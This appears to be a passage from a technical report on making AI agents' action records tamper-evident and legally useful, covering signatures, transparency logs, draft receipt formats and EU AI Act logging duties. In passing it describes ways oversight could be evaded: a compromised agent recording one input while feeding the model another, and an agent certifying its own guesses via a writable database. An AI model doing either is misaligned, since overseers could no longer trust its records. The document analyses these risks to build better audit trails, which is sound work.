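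Toraman also limits what verifying software may conclude. Without a checkpoint, the software must report that it cannot tell whether entries are missing from the end of the chain, rather than report that none are. If a checkpoint and a chain conflict, the software must report the conflict but not a cause, because the retailer might have deleted entries, signed two histories or made a mistake. A checkpoint with an unverified signature cannot count against the chain, because otherwise anyone could make up a checkpoint and use it to accuse someone of destroying records.

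### Rewriting the whole chain with the same key

The retailer has the signing key, so it could remove the warehouse's email and every entry that refers to it, recompute all the digests and sign them again. Nothing in the new file would show that an earlier version existed.

Clifford argues that signatures and outside anchors both put evidence beyond the control of the system that produced the record. This is true of signatures only if someone else already holds a signed copy. The retailer can use its key to sign as many other versions as it likes, but it would struggle to disown the copy someone else holds, because that copy also bears its signature.

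An outside timestamp makes a rewrite harder to hide. The retailer sends a digest to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the digest and the time. The authority never sees the record. If the retailer obtained a token for `h_13` on 2 June, that token would not match the rewritten chain, and a new token would carry a later date. The times that the harness writes into the record can't replace an outside timestamp, because the signer chooses them.

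Clifford acknowledges that a token does not show whether the producer also made a different record and discarded it. A retailer that timestamped two versions on 2 June could choose months later which one to show. A transparency service makes this riskier for the retailer, because it keeps registered statements in a log that others can inspect. The table compares these protections. Its last three rows assume that the producer also chained and signed the entries.

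| Protection | Edit to entry 5 by someone without the key | Last two entries deleted | Whole chain rewritten with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain only | Visible unless the forger recomputes the digests | Hidden | Hidden |
| Hash chain and signatures | Visible to anyone with the public key | Hidden | Hidden |
| Timestamp on `h_13` from 2 June | Visible | Visible to a reader who expects that timestamp | Visible to such a reader, unless the retailer timestamped both versions that day |
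| Checkpoint for entry 13, held by the supplier | Visible | Visible to the supplier | Visible to the supplier |
| Every entry registered with an honest transparency service | Visible | Visible to readers who search the log | Visible to readers who search the log |

### Registering a record with a transparency service

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), which the IETF published as RFC 9943 in June 2026, describes the SCITT architecture for such a service. An issuer, here the retailer, signs a statement and submits it. The service verifies the signature, applies its own published registration policy, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed proof of registration. The supplier can later check that proof without contacting the service. SCITT documents call the proof a "receipt", but "registration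 proof" avoids confusion with receipts for agents' actions.

The architecture's examples, such as lists of a program's components, come from software supply chains, but the design also works for other kinds of statement. The service can register a record it cannot read, so the retailer could keep its invoices private by encrypting the record or registering only its digest.

A Merkle tree lets the service prove that the record is in its log with much less data than sending the supplier every digest, which would take about 32 megabytes for a million entries. The service combines the entries' digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this with the results until one digest is left. It then signs this last digest, called the root.

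Suppose a log has eight entries with digests `L1` to `L8`, and the retailer's record is the eighth. The supplier computes `L8` from its own copy. The service sends three more digests: `L7`, `P` (which covers `L5` and `L6`) and `Q` (which covers `L1` to `L4`). In simplified form, the supplier then computes:

```
A    = H(L7 || L8)
B    = H(P  || A)
root = H(Q  || B)
```

If the supplier's copy differs from the registered record by even a single character, the calculation produces a different root. Checking a record in a log of eight entries takes three digests, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 digests, which take up 640 bytes.

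*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the format of these proofs. The IETF published it as RFC 9942, also in June 2026. COSE is a standard way to sign compact binary data. The recommended format leaves out the root, so the reader's software must compute the root from the record and then check the service's signature on it. If the proof included the root, faulty software might accept a valid signature without noticing that the record produced a different root.

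### A log that shows different people different histories

An inclusion proof connects a record to one root, but it doesn't show that the service has only one log. A dishonest service could put the original invoice record in one log and the rewritten version in another. It could then give the supplier a valid proof from the first and the retailer's auditor a valid proof from the second. SCITT documents call this equivocation.

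Part of the verification is a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of a log begins with every entry from an older version, unchanged and in the same order. In an example from Steele and colleagues, six digests connect a log of 20 entries to the same log at 104 entries. A reader who keeps an old root can use such a proof to detect whether a service has changed earlier entries.

A service can keep two logs, show each reader only one, extend both properly, and give every reader valid consistency proofs indefinitely. Readers can expose this only by comparing what they have seen. For example, the supplier could give its registration proof to the auditor, who would look for the same record in the log that the service shows the auditor. Birkholz and colleagues require every service to keep a single history and provide inclusion proofs, but they leave consistency proofs optional. As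 with the untrusted logger that Crosby and Wallach studied, the protection depends on outsiders checking.

In the June 2026 version of the draft, Toraman presented registration as a way to protect against equivocation. In the August version, Toraman withdrew that claim for offline readers who hold only a proof, because they would also need consistency proofs and someone to monitor the log, neither of which the draft specifies.

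Registering a record with two independent services makes equivocation harder, because both would have to take part. Slides from a July 2026 meeting of the IETF (2026) report a test in which one statement was registered with two services and both proofs verified.

The retailer could also register only the records that suit it. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to accept a signed statement only if they can find a registration proof from a service they trust. This gives the retailer a reason to register any record it may later want to rely on, but readers still won't learn of a record it never registered.

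### Records that nobody can check

Verification can fail even if nobody has tampered with anything. If two programs use slightly different canonical forms, an honest record will look altered.

The first Testimony Record draft had a more basic fault. It relied on a digest to reveal alterations but did not specify the algorithm, how to write out the entries or what order to put them in. Two programs that followed the draft would have computed different digests for the same record, and no reader could have recomputed either one. Even so, the draft called its highest level of conformance "Verifiable". Clifford discovered the problem in their own software, which used two conflicting, undocumented rules for computing the digest.

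The September 2026 version includes the four-step rule, and Clifford's checking program now recomputes the digest instead of accepting the one in the record. Clifford has written two such programs in different programming languages and tests them against each other. But Clifford knew of no implementations by other people, so it is unclear whether someone else could reproduce the digests from the text alone.

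Other formats have similar trouble. According to the IETF slides, Mih reported on tests among seven independent parties in which four separate codebases produced identical bytes. Mih complained that every draft has its own rules for the canonical form, which fields to leave out, and whether to use a digest's 32 bytes or its 64 hexadecimal characters. The last choice matters because the two inputs produce different results, which caused a problem for one participant. Mih proposed a shared specification covering only the steps from a record to its digest. The proposal grew out of Mih's own draft, but the need for it seems real. Without a shared specification, an auditor may have to learn a separate procedure for each company's records.

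### Stolen keys

A thief who has the retailer's signing key can rewrite records just as the retailer could. Once the retailer announces that it has revoked the key, readers should reject any signature made with it after the announcement. To do that, they need to know when each signature was made, but they can't rely on the date in the record because the thief can write any date there.

An outside timestamp can show whether a record was signed before its key was revoked, but only if the timestamp covers the signature. Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert warn against confusing this with a timestamp on the content in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*. Suppose a retailer timestamps an unsigned payment approval on 2 June and then abandons it. In October, after the retailer has revoked a stolen key, the thief uses that key to sign the approval. Software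 that mistakes the June timestamp for the time of signing would accept the approval, whereas a timestamp on the signature would show October.

Toraman provides no way to revoke or replace a key within a chain, so a company that changes its key must start a new chain. Toraman's checks catch someone who adds entries under an existing agent's name with a different key identifier, but not someone who uses another trusted key to add entries under a new agent name.

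An attacker could also steal a transparency service's key and issue false registration proofs. The SCITT architecture allows the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new proofs with a new key. Issuers would presumably then have to re-register any legitimate statements logged after that point. Birkholz and colleagues do not specify how to revoke keys.

### Which of these documents are standards

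The SCITT architecture, the format for registration proofs and the timestamp document are on the IETF's standards track, which requires public review and broad agreement. By July 2026 the IETF had approved SCRAPI, a standard way for software to submit statements to a transparency service, and was preparing it for publication. The IETF slides list five figures in the published RFC 9943 with syntax errors that cause software to reject the examples, but the errors don't affect the format itself.

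None of these standards specifies what an agent's record should contain. Many overlapping drafts from 2026 cover this, but most are individual submissions with no standing as standards.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's whole session. It too is an individual draft, although two of its three authors also worked on the SCITT standards. A record must have a format version, an identifier and a session. It may also include the time of creation, the program that made the recording, the files that changed and who changed them, and the state of the code repository. The session is a list of entries of six types: user messages, model replies, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. Each entry can refer to a parent entry, so a reader can match a result to its call. The producer can sign the whole record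 with COSE and register it with a transparency service.

The format is meant to let companies convert different vendors' logs into one structure. A record of the invoice task would contain the agent's calls to open the four files, what each call returned and the request to the manager. None of the six types covers contradictions, so a reader would have to notice that the delivery dates in the returned emails conflict.

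A signature shows only that a recording has not changed since someone signed it. The draft's backers claimed too much when, in slides for an IETF meeting in March 2026, they offered cryptographic proof that recorded behaviour equals actual behaviour. The draft's plan to add evidence about how the recording was made could narrow the gap between what a signature shows and what they claimed. The backers also asked for a working group devoted to these records or, failing that, for the work to go to the existing VCON group, which works on a format for recorded conversations. At the IETF meeting in July, a further proposal described how to carry the records inside that format.

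*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) covers many of the same topics as Toraman. In its design, the company that operates the agent signs the records, and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the transparency service. This separation would help the supplier because the retailer could not secretly alter the log. The July slides also mention AUDIT, a possible IETF group that could take on agent records but did not yet exist.

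| Document | Standing |
|---|---|
| SCITT architecture (RFC 9943) | Standards-track RFC, June 2026 |
| COSE receipts (RFC 9942) | Standards-track RFC, June 2026 |
| SCRAPI | Approved and awaiting publication in July 2026 |
| Toraman's receipt profile | Individual draft; the August 2026 version expires on 16 February 2027 |
| Clifford's Testimony Record | Individual draft; the September 2026 version expires on 9 March 2027 |
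| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Individual draft; the February 2026 version had an expiry date of 29 August 2026 |
| Emirdag's execution profile | Individual draft; the April 2026 version had an expiry date of 15 October 2026 |

Records may have to last much longer than the drafts that define them. To recompute a digest, a reader needs the exact rules the producer followed, so a company that adopts one of these formats should keep a copy of the draft version it used.

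## The view that a record should claim only what it can show

A digest and a signature can show the supplier that nobody has altered the invoice record, but not that the retailer owed €18,000 or that the money arrived. Some designers think a record format should state this limit openly and claim nothing beyond it. Toraman argues this most fully, in a 97-page draft, much of which covers what its receipts do not establish.

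### The argument for narrow receipts

Toraman writes that "being narrow is the point" and argues that a record which claims more than it can support is worse than no record. Suppose someone clicks "yes" in the retailer's harness, which sends a payment request to the bank and then signs a record that reads "approved by the finance manager and paid". The signature covers the whole sentence, but the harness has evidence only of a click and a request. An insurer could not tell which words were guesses and might settle a claim because of them, whereas without the record it would have asked the manager and the bank.

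The claim that an overstated record is "worse than no record" is too strong as a general rule. An auditor with time to investigate would rather have the overstated record than nothing, because it gives a name and an amount to ask about. The argument works best for readers who will act on a record without asking anyone else. There are likely many such readers, because much of the appeal of a signed record is that people don't have to ask.

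A valid receipt in Toraman's format does not establish that the agent was correct, safe or wise, that its inputs were true or complete, that a named person approved the exact action beforehand, or that the intended effect occurred. It also cannot show that the agent did nothing else outside the part of the system that issues receipts. Toraman's draft forbids anyone who issues or relies on a receipt from implying that it proves any of these things. The draft is an individual submission without IETF endorsement, so its rules bind only people who choose to follow them.

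Individual fields have equally narrow meanings. `HUMAN` in the principal field gives the kind of authority behind an action but does not identify the person. The risk class is the issuer's own rating. The verdict `EXECUTED` means that the software sent the action or tried to, and does not show what happened next.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Toraman's June version had a single disclaimer about the "real-world outcome" of an action. In July, reviewers on the SCITT mailing list found that this phrase covered three claims, which the August version separates:

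| Claim | What it means | Who could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | A named, accountable person approved this exact action before it ran | The approver |
| Reported outcome | The system that received the request reported how it ended | That system, using its own definition of success |
| Physical effect | The intended change in the world took place | A witness using a test that someone fixed beforehand |

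Suppose the retailer's agent tells a warehouse robot to move the 400 chairs to a loading bay. The warehouse supervisor approves the move, and the robot's controller reports success because the arm completed its programmed path. The approval and the report are both genuine, but the gripper never closed, and a worker finds the chairs where they were. On another day, the chairs might reach the bay even though the supervisor had approved moving a different order.

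A receipt contains no evidence of the reported outcome or the physical effect. For prior authorization, it contains at most a name the issuer entered. Toraman therefore forbids issuers from presenting a receipt as proof of any of the three, and wants the evidence for each to be in separate signed documents. A shared digest can show that several documents concern the same action, but it does not prove that anyone authorized that action.

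Other formats divide the work in similar ways. Mih's action capsule, described in an IETF draft, leaves permission to other records and distinguishes an action the agent sent from one whose result it observed. According to the draft, a producer cannot present an attempt as a completion. That seems too strong, since a dishonest producer could presumably make up a result. Wilder (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Physical-Site Engagement Receipts*, defines a separate signed record for physical work at a particular site.

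Toraman also warns that someone could pass off genuine evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A record made after a payment cannot serve as permission for it, even if its signature is valid. If an automatic rule permitted the payment, a receipt with the verdict `ALLOWED` does not show that a manager approved it. Each approval should cover only one attempt, so if the bank rejects the €18,000 payment and the harness tries again, a careful verifier would look for a permission that covers the second attempt. The times in the receipts cannot prove that approval came first, because the signer chooses them. These points are guidance, since Toraman has not defined the approval documents that a verifier would need.

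With those documents, the approval could carry a signature from the finance manager's own key instead of only a typed name. A reader could check that this key had signed the approval for this payment, but could not tell whether the manager was holding the device or understood what it displayed.

### Valid receipts that do not answer the question

Toraman wants verifying software to report separately whether a receipt is valid and whether it answers the reader's question. If the supplier asks for independent proof that the chairs moved, the software should mark a valid receipt from the retailer "insufficient", because "invalid" would wrongly suggest a fault in the receipt. A receipt can never count as independent proof, since its issuer is the party whose account is in question.

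When a record does not show that an event happened, software must distinguish four cases: the issuer made no claim, a claim may exist but the reader received no acceptable evidence of it, the question does not apply, or the evidence is inconclusive. None of these means the event did not happen. If the retailer leaves the bank's confirmation out of the file it sends, the supplier's software may report that it received no confirmation, but not that the bank never paid.

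### Levels in the Testimony Record

Clifford applies the same principle by defining four levels that a Testimony Record can reach. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| TR-1, Recorded | The entries have the right fields, unique identifiers and times in order |
| TR-2, Explained | Every belief lists its evidence, even if the list is empty, and the record keeps both sides of every conflict |
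| TR-3, Gated | Risk ratings come from outside the model's control, and a named human other than the proposer approved each high-risk action that ran |
| TR-4, Verifiable | A digest matches the entries it covers, and any outside timestamp is for that digest |

The invoice record would reach TR-4 if its omitted fields were restored and its digest were correct, even though nothing supports the supplier's bank account and the delivery date is unsettled. The levels measure how the record presents such gaps, not whether the retailer should have paid. The digest also would not protect the supplier from the retailer, who can recompute it. Clifford therefore advises readers to look at the type of protection, not the level.

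The levels also combine two kinds of check. A reader can settle a *verified* check from the record alone. In the invoice record, for example, a reader can confirm that both claims about the delivery date are present and that the digest matches the listed entries. An *attested* check concerns a statement in the record that a reader cannot confirm from the record alone, such as that the "high" risk rating came from company policy or that the finance manager's name came from the single sign-on system.

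Clifford asks software that reports a level to state how many checks of each kind the level depends on, and Clifford's own checking program does so. The first version of the draft did not distinguish between the kinds of check, and the second version's abstract still describes every level as mechanically verifiable rather than asserted. That is wrong for TR-3, which depends heavily on attested checks.

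Because the levels are cumulative, they also mix whether a system controls its actions with whether a reader can detect changes to its record. Phill Clapham reported that Clifford's checking program did not award TR-3 to any record without decisions. A system that took no actions therefore could not reach TR-4, however well it protected its record. Clifford added the `scope` entry so that such a system could, and asks for its result to be reported as "TR-4, record only". But the producer writes this entry, so the producer of a system that pays invoices could declare that the system takes no actions, leave out its decisions and reach TR-4 without recording any approvals. Clifford acknowledges this weakness and recommends outside attestation to readers who need more than the producer's word.

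### An overstated claim and a legal disclaimer

The first version of Clifford's draft broke its own principle by claiming that none of the eight surveyed systems records who approved an action. Clifford withdrew the claim a day later, writing that an unsupported assertion did not belong in a document that argues against them.

In the first version, Clifford also called the second checking program "independent". In the second version, Clifford acknowledges that it is not, in the sense that matters, because Clifford wrote both programs. These corrections are to Clifford's credit, but they also show how easily a writer committed to narrow claims can make a broad one.

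Clifford's refusal to claim compliance with the EU AI Act follows from the same principle. TR-1 reflects the Act's record-keeping rules, and TR-3 makes it possible to attribute oversight to a person. But the Act requires oversight by people who are able to intervene, and whether a company meets that requirement depends on how it uses its system. The invoice record can name the finance manager, but it cannot show that the manager had the time, information and power to stop the payment.

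### Certifying a source without certifying its answers

Agents also rely on information from outside sources, and a record can overstate how trustworthy that information is. Bondar (2026), in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, calls it "semantic laundering" when poorly supported information gains credibility by arriving through a trusted tool. Bondar proposes a remedy modelled on website certificate authorities, which confirm who runs a site without judging what its pages say.

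Under Bondar's design, an authority would audit an organisation, such as a court records service, and certify its signing key for a particular field. All of an agent's queries would pass through an intermediary. The organisation would sign the query, its answer, the time, the agent's identifier and a random number together, so that nobody could swap in another answer or replay an old one. The intermediary would check the signature, log the exchange and withhold any answer that failed the check.

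Bondar argues that the intermediary should not judge the answers themselves. To do so, it would have to decide what each answer claims and how well the evidence supports it, and with enough traffic these judgements would turn into routine approval. Agents would then trust an answer because it carried a "certified" label, which would be semantic laundering again.

The design does not fully escape this problem. An answer with a valid certificate receives the source's institutional standing in its field, and an answer without one receives zero. Bondar's opening example is a trusted tool that returns information originating in a retracted study. A certified medical database could sign the same information, and the agent would give it the database's full standing. Bondar treats errors by certified sources as out of scope. The zero rule is also a problem because neither the supplier nor the retailer's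 warehouse is likely to be a certified source, so a strict intermediary could keep both delivery emails from the invoice agent.

An agent could get its own guesses certified. Suppose the invoice agent guesses that the delivery date is 14 May and enters it in a certified stock database. When it later queries the database, it gets its own entry back with a valid signature. Bondar checked a formal model of the design for this loop. When agents had no write access, the check covered 286 states and found no loop, but when they had write access, it found one within three steps. The highest of Bondar's four attestation levels therefore requires a safeguard, such as read-only access for agents.

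That level, WAL-3, also requires every query to pass through the intermediary. Bondar recommends it for medical decision support because such use is "safety-critical". A hospital could easily mistake WAL-3 for a grade of medical safety, though meeting it does not show that the answers are right.

### Disclaimers that nobody reads

An obvious objection to narrow records is that few people read the documents that state their limits. A finance manager who sees "valid" beside a receipt is unlikely to have read Toraman's 97-page document. Evidence on how people interpret such marks gives some reason for concern.

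Marketing makes this worse. Raucle's *Cryptographic Provenance for AI Workflows* (2026) announces a signed receipt format and says that a single command will show whether a safety filter ran before an agent sent an email. It later states that the receipts do not prove the model received the input they record, because a compromised agent could record one input and give the model another. Similarly, a signature shows only that someone holding the key reported that the filter ran. Raucle states the limitation clearly, but a reader who stops at the example will believe the stronger claim.

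One remedy would be to put the disclaimer in the receipt. Someone on the SCITT list suggested a field for physical completion that would default to "none". Toraman rejected the idea because a new field would change the digests of receipts that used it, and because readers could not tell from a default whether the issuer had considered the question or had never heard of it. The second reason is persuasive, but Toraman's format forbids extra fields, so a receipt sent on its own cannot include a formal statement of its limits.

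Toraman replies that the software should display the limits, so that readers don't have to remember them. But of the five verifying programs Toraman tested, only one warns users when a signature identifies a key but not a particular agent, and only one reports that it has not checked for missing entries at the end of a chain.

The programs also missed plain contradictions. Toraman gave all five the same five faulty receipts, each for a money transfer with a risk rating of `CRITICAL`. One was marked both as a simulation and as a real, executed action, and another was dated to the 45th day of month 13. Every program accepted every receipt, so all 25 results were wrong. The contradiction about simulation matters most, because the issuer could later call the transfer a rehearsal while the other party called it real. Toraman reported that a fix for these faults was under way. Publishing such results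 is consistent with the narrow view, but the results show that "valid" can mean less in current software than it should under even a narrow specification.

Akmon is a tool for recording agent sessions. Its *Compliance and evidence* states that the tool is not a certification and does not guarantee compliance with any regulation. Akmon leaves key management, retention, access and legal interpretation to the user's organisation. It labels each record as `full`, meaning that someone can replay the session, or `structural`, meaning that the record shows only the session's outline. A user can make the checking command fail on an outline by requiring a full recording. Such a failure is much harder to overlook than a paragraph of caveats, but the user has to know to set that requirement.

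### Leaving the judgement to someone else

Another objection is that narrow records do not answer the question people care about most. The supplier wants to know whether the retailer owes it €900, and a receipt that lists everything it does not establish may seem of little use. A company could also publish many valid receipts and appear accountable without defending any of its decisions.

Supporters of the narrow view reply that the party producing a record is poorly placed to make that judgement. If the retailer's harness added "payment correct" to its receipts, the supplier would have no more reason to accept the retailer's case. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) relies on an architecture in which an auditor decides whether an agent's behaviour matched what the user wanted and what the agent had permission to do. The auditor needs records with clear limits, so that they can see what the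 records leave open and check it elsewhere. Lawyers and certifiers can then apply their own standards to the evidence.

This is a good reply as long as the other evidence exists. Toraman leaves the formats for a machine's reported outcome and for physical observations undefined, and none of the five programs can establish that two signers belong to independent organisations. Toraman has published a companion format for checking a payment receipt against a public ledger. An ordinary bank transfer does not appear on a public ledger, so the retailer would still have to ask the bank or the supplier to confirm that the €18,000 arrived.

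## The view that a record should be written to meet legal duties

Companies mostly keep records because a law, a regulator or a contract requires them to. Some designers therefore start with a list of those duties and choose a record's fields to match. On this view, the furniture retailer should ask which laws apply to its agent, what each law requires the retailer to keep, and for how long.

*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) applies this approach to an existing format for signed receipts. The format's only required fields are the receipt's type, time and issuer. It sets no period for keeping receipts and does not require an outside timestamp. The retailer could follow the format exactly, delete every receipt after a week and have nothing to show an inspector. A legal duty can specify who must keep which records, for how long, and who may demand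 to see them. It also gives an engineer grounds to refuse when a manager wants to keep fewer records to save on storage.

Such records may also help a company defend itself. According to Gomes Marques, Texas's AI law protects organisations that substantially comply with a recognised risk-management framework and have an internal review process. A company could present its receipts as evidence that it met these conditions.

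### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides its record-keeping duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
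| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 mostly leaves the choice of fields to the provider. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article specifies the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

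Article 12 does not mention signatures or hash chains, and for most systems it does not require the name of anyone who approved an action. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) overstates the article's requirements by including tamper-evident storage and attributed records of human intervention. Other parts of the Act, such as its cybersecurity rules, may give a provider reason to protect its logs. But Gomes Marques accepts that signed receipts are only one way to meet the logging duty. A company that recorded only what Article 12 requires could keep an ordinary log that contained less than the invoice record and that no outsider could verify.

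Whether the duties apply depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants and assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. Paying a supplier's invoice is not among them, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk. If the retailer then used the same software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the system would fall under Annex III, even though the model, the harness and the record format were the same. A field that reads "high-risk: no" therefore contains the retailer's own legal opinion, and a new use could make it wrong.

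### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them. The duties in the table now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were postponed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready in time.

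Systems already on the market get more time. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring agent in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to that copy or to later copies of the same model unless the provider significantly changes the design. Agents change often, so a company may need to show what it changed and when. Recording software versions and dates would help, though someone would still have to decide whether a change was significant. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

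Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and have only given Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. But the limited changes also give people designing records a reason to carry on, since the logging duties will probably be much the same when they arrive.

The late standards are a bigger problem for designers than the new dates. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the Official Journal for this purpose) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following an Internet-Draft, or an international standard by itself, creates no such presumption. In January 2026, Kamimura listed ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, as a draft still in development. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers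 logging, transparency and human oversight. A company that adopts a receipt format before there is a harmonised standard may later find that it recorded the wrong things.

### Three fields and the duties behind them

The first version of the Compliance Receipts profile, which Gomes Marques published in May 2026, covered only EU duties under Articles 12 and 26 of the AI Act and Article 17 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms handle IT failures and cyberattacks. The ninth version, dated 31 August, is 140 pages long and adds seven American laws, rules and frameworks, including AI laws in Colorado and Texas, security rules for health data and record-keeping rules for stockbrokers. The profile is an individual draft, and Gomes Marques is affiliated with Asqav, which makes software that issues these receipts.

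A Compliance Receipt typically records whether a policy allowed an action. In the July version, Gomes Marques forbids software from writing `allow` when it has not checked any policy. The software must instead write `observation` or issue no receipt. A reader can then distinguish an agent that had permission to rank applicants from one that nobody had made rules for.

The `policy_digest` field holds a digest of the policy in force at the time. It supports compliance with Article 26(1), which requires a deployer to use a system according to the provider's instructions. Suppose the retailer's policy lets the hiring agent reject applicants automatically. An inspector's software obtains the policy file, recomputes its digest and rejects the receipt if the digests don't match. The software does not compare the policy with the provider's instructions; Gomes Marques treats that comparison as a separate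 task for the deployer. If the instructions forbid automatic rejection, the digests will still match, even though the receipt records a policy that puts the retailer in breach.

The `risk_class` field serves the part of Article 12 about identifying risks. If the retailer's risk documents treat an action as risky, the action's receipt must carry the relevant label, so that an inspector can find all such receipts with one query. But the retailer writes those documents, and if it never considered age discrimination, no receipt will carry a label for it, even if the agent ranks many older applicants last.

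The `incident_class` field helps meet the duty in Article 17 of DORA to track, log and classify IT incidents. DORA applies to the furniture retailer's bank but not to the retailer itself. If a faulty update makes the bank's payment agent send the supplier's €18,000 twice, the bank must record the type of incident using terms that map to the EU's official reporting categories. Nobody can add a field to a receipt after it is signed, so if the bank discovers the double payment a week later, it would presumably have to put the classification in a new receipt.

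Legal deadlines also affect how often companies should obtain outside timestamps. Gomes Marques recommends obtaining them at least every 24 hours in general, and at least every hour under DORA, because a bank may have only four hours to send its first notice of an incident.

For human oversight, the profile covers actions the agent had permission to take but the deployer's own documents mark as needing review. Either a designated person must review the receipt, or the company must issue a further receipt explaining why nobody did. Gomes Marques leaves the reviewer's competence, training and authority to the deployer. The profile does not map any field to Article 14, which concerns the system's design.

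### How long to keep the receipts

Gomes Marques counts the AI Act's six months by the calendar, so a company must keep a receipt from 2 June until at least 2 December. A company that counts days instead should use 184, because six calendar months can last that long, as from 1 August to 31 January. For financial firms, the draft recommends 1,827 days, the longest that five calendar years can last. Companies must also keep the public keys for as long as the receipts, or nobody can check the old signatures.

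The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a commercial dispute. Even if the Act applied to the invoice agent, the retailer could comply and still delete the log in December, although suppliers usually have years to sue over an unpaid sum such as €900. The duty mainly supports the supervision of high-risk systems, so a company that wants evidence for its own disputes would need to keep its logs for longer.

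Some of the draft's retention periods rest on its author's reading of the law. Gomes Marques acknowledges that the American security rules for health data set no explicit period for keeping individual audit logs. The draft applies six years by analogy with the period for documents about policies and procedures. This is cautious, but a reader who sees "six years" beside a legal citation could easily think the law requires that period for audit logs.

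### A framework that records decisions and leaves out legal judgements

Kamimura's framework has the more limited aim of recording what an automated system decided, when, and based on which inputs. It does not cover whether the decision was correct or fair. It also excludes permissions, risk classification and approval procedures, though the people responsible for them may use the records as evidence.

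The framework has three layers. The integrity layer protects records with digests, chains and outside anchors. The provenance layer identifies the system that made a decision, its inputs and the result. The accountability layer helps organisations establish who was responsible for what and package the evidence for auditors and regulators. Kamimura defines no file format and relies on existing IETF work such as SCITT for the technical parts.

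For the hiring agent, such a record could show which application the agent read, which version of the model ranked it and where the applicant placed. It would not include a judgment on whether the ranking was discriminatory or whether the retailer needed a recruiter's approval. An employment lawyer could work from the record without first separating the facts from the retailer's legal opinions.

Kamimura leaves sector-specific rules to separate documents called profiles. A hospital and a trading firm could use the same basic structure with different legal mappings, and a change in the law would mean revising a profile but not the framework. This is an advantage over putting the names of laws into every record.

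Kamimura is more ambitious about completeness, writing that auditors should be able to prove they have received every record by combining numbered records with a transparency service's consistency proofs. These methods can reveal deletions and gaps in the numbering, but not actions that the software never recorded, a limit that Gomes Marques acknowledges.

### What a legal label can show

Compliance Receipts can include a field called `eu_ai_act_articles`, in which the producer lists articles of the Act, such as `Article-12`. Nobody checks the list, so the retailer could put `Article-12` on every receipt its hiring agent produced while recording only half of the agent's actions. Whenever a producer fills in the field, the issuing platform must set another field, `framework_mappings_self_declared`, to true, even if the producer set it to false. Readers can then see that the list is the producer's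 own claim.

Gomes Marques writes that the profile "creates no evidentiary presumption under Union or national law". A court or regulator therefore does not have to presume that the retailer met a duty just because it holds valid receipts. A valid receipt also does not prove that the company's policy was lawful. For systems that need a conformity assessment before they go on sale, receipts could at most be part of the evidence.

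Other parts of the draft are less cautious. Gomes Marques recommends that verifying software report a list called `regimes_satisfied`, with entries such as `eu_ai_act`. An entry means that a receipt meets the draft's own requirements for that law, not that the company has complied with the law. The draft allows for a disclaimer that these flags are only advisory, but it goes in the bundle of files the company sends, while the flags appear beside each receipt. A name such as `fields_present_for` would have been safer.

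Some of the mappings are also loose. An American rule lets stockbrokers keep electronic records in a system that can recreate an original after someone modifies or deletes it. Gomes Marques argues that hash chains, timestamps and retention help show that a system can do this. Only the retained copy helps recreate the original, because a hash cannot restore lost text, and a broker could keep a copy without a hash chain.

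### When the law changes after the record is signed

Kamimura's draft, published in January, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Act's logging duties become enforceable. That was correct at the time, but the EU adopted a postponement of those duties on 8 July, four days before the draft expired.

A wrong label in a signed receipt can't be corrected the way a wrong date in a draft can. Suppose the retailer's warehouse robot uses AI to stop its arm when a person comes close. Under the original Act, Article 12 would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The 2026 regulation moves machinery to a different part of Annex I, so Article 12 no longer applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Any of the robot's receipts labelled `Article-12` in June 2026 would now cite an article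 that will not directly govern the robot.

More changes of this kind are likely. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already provide equivalent protection, so that companies need not also follow certain requirements of the AI Act. The requirements it may limit include Articles 12, 14 and 19.

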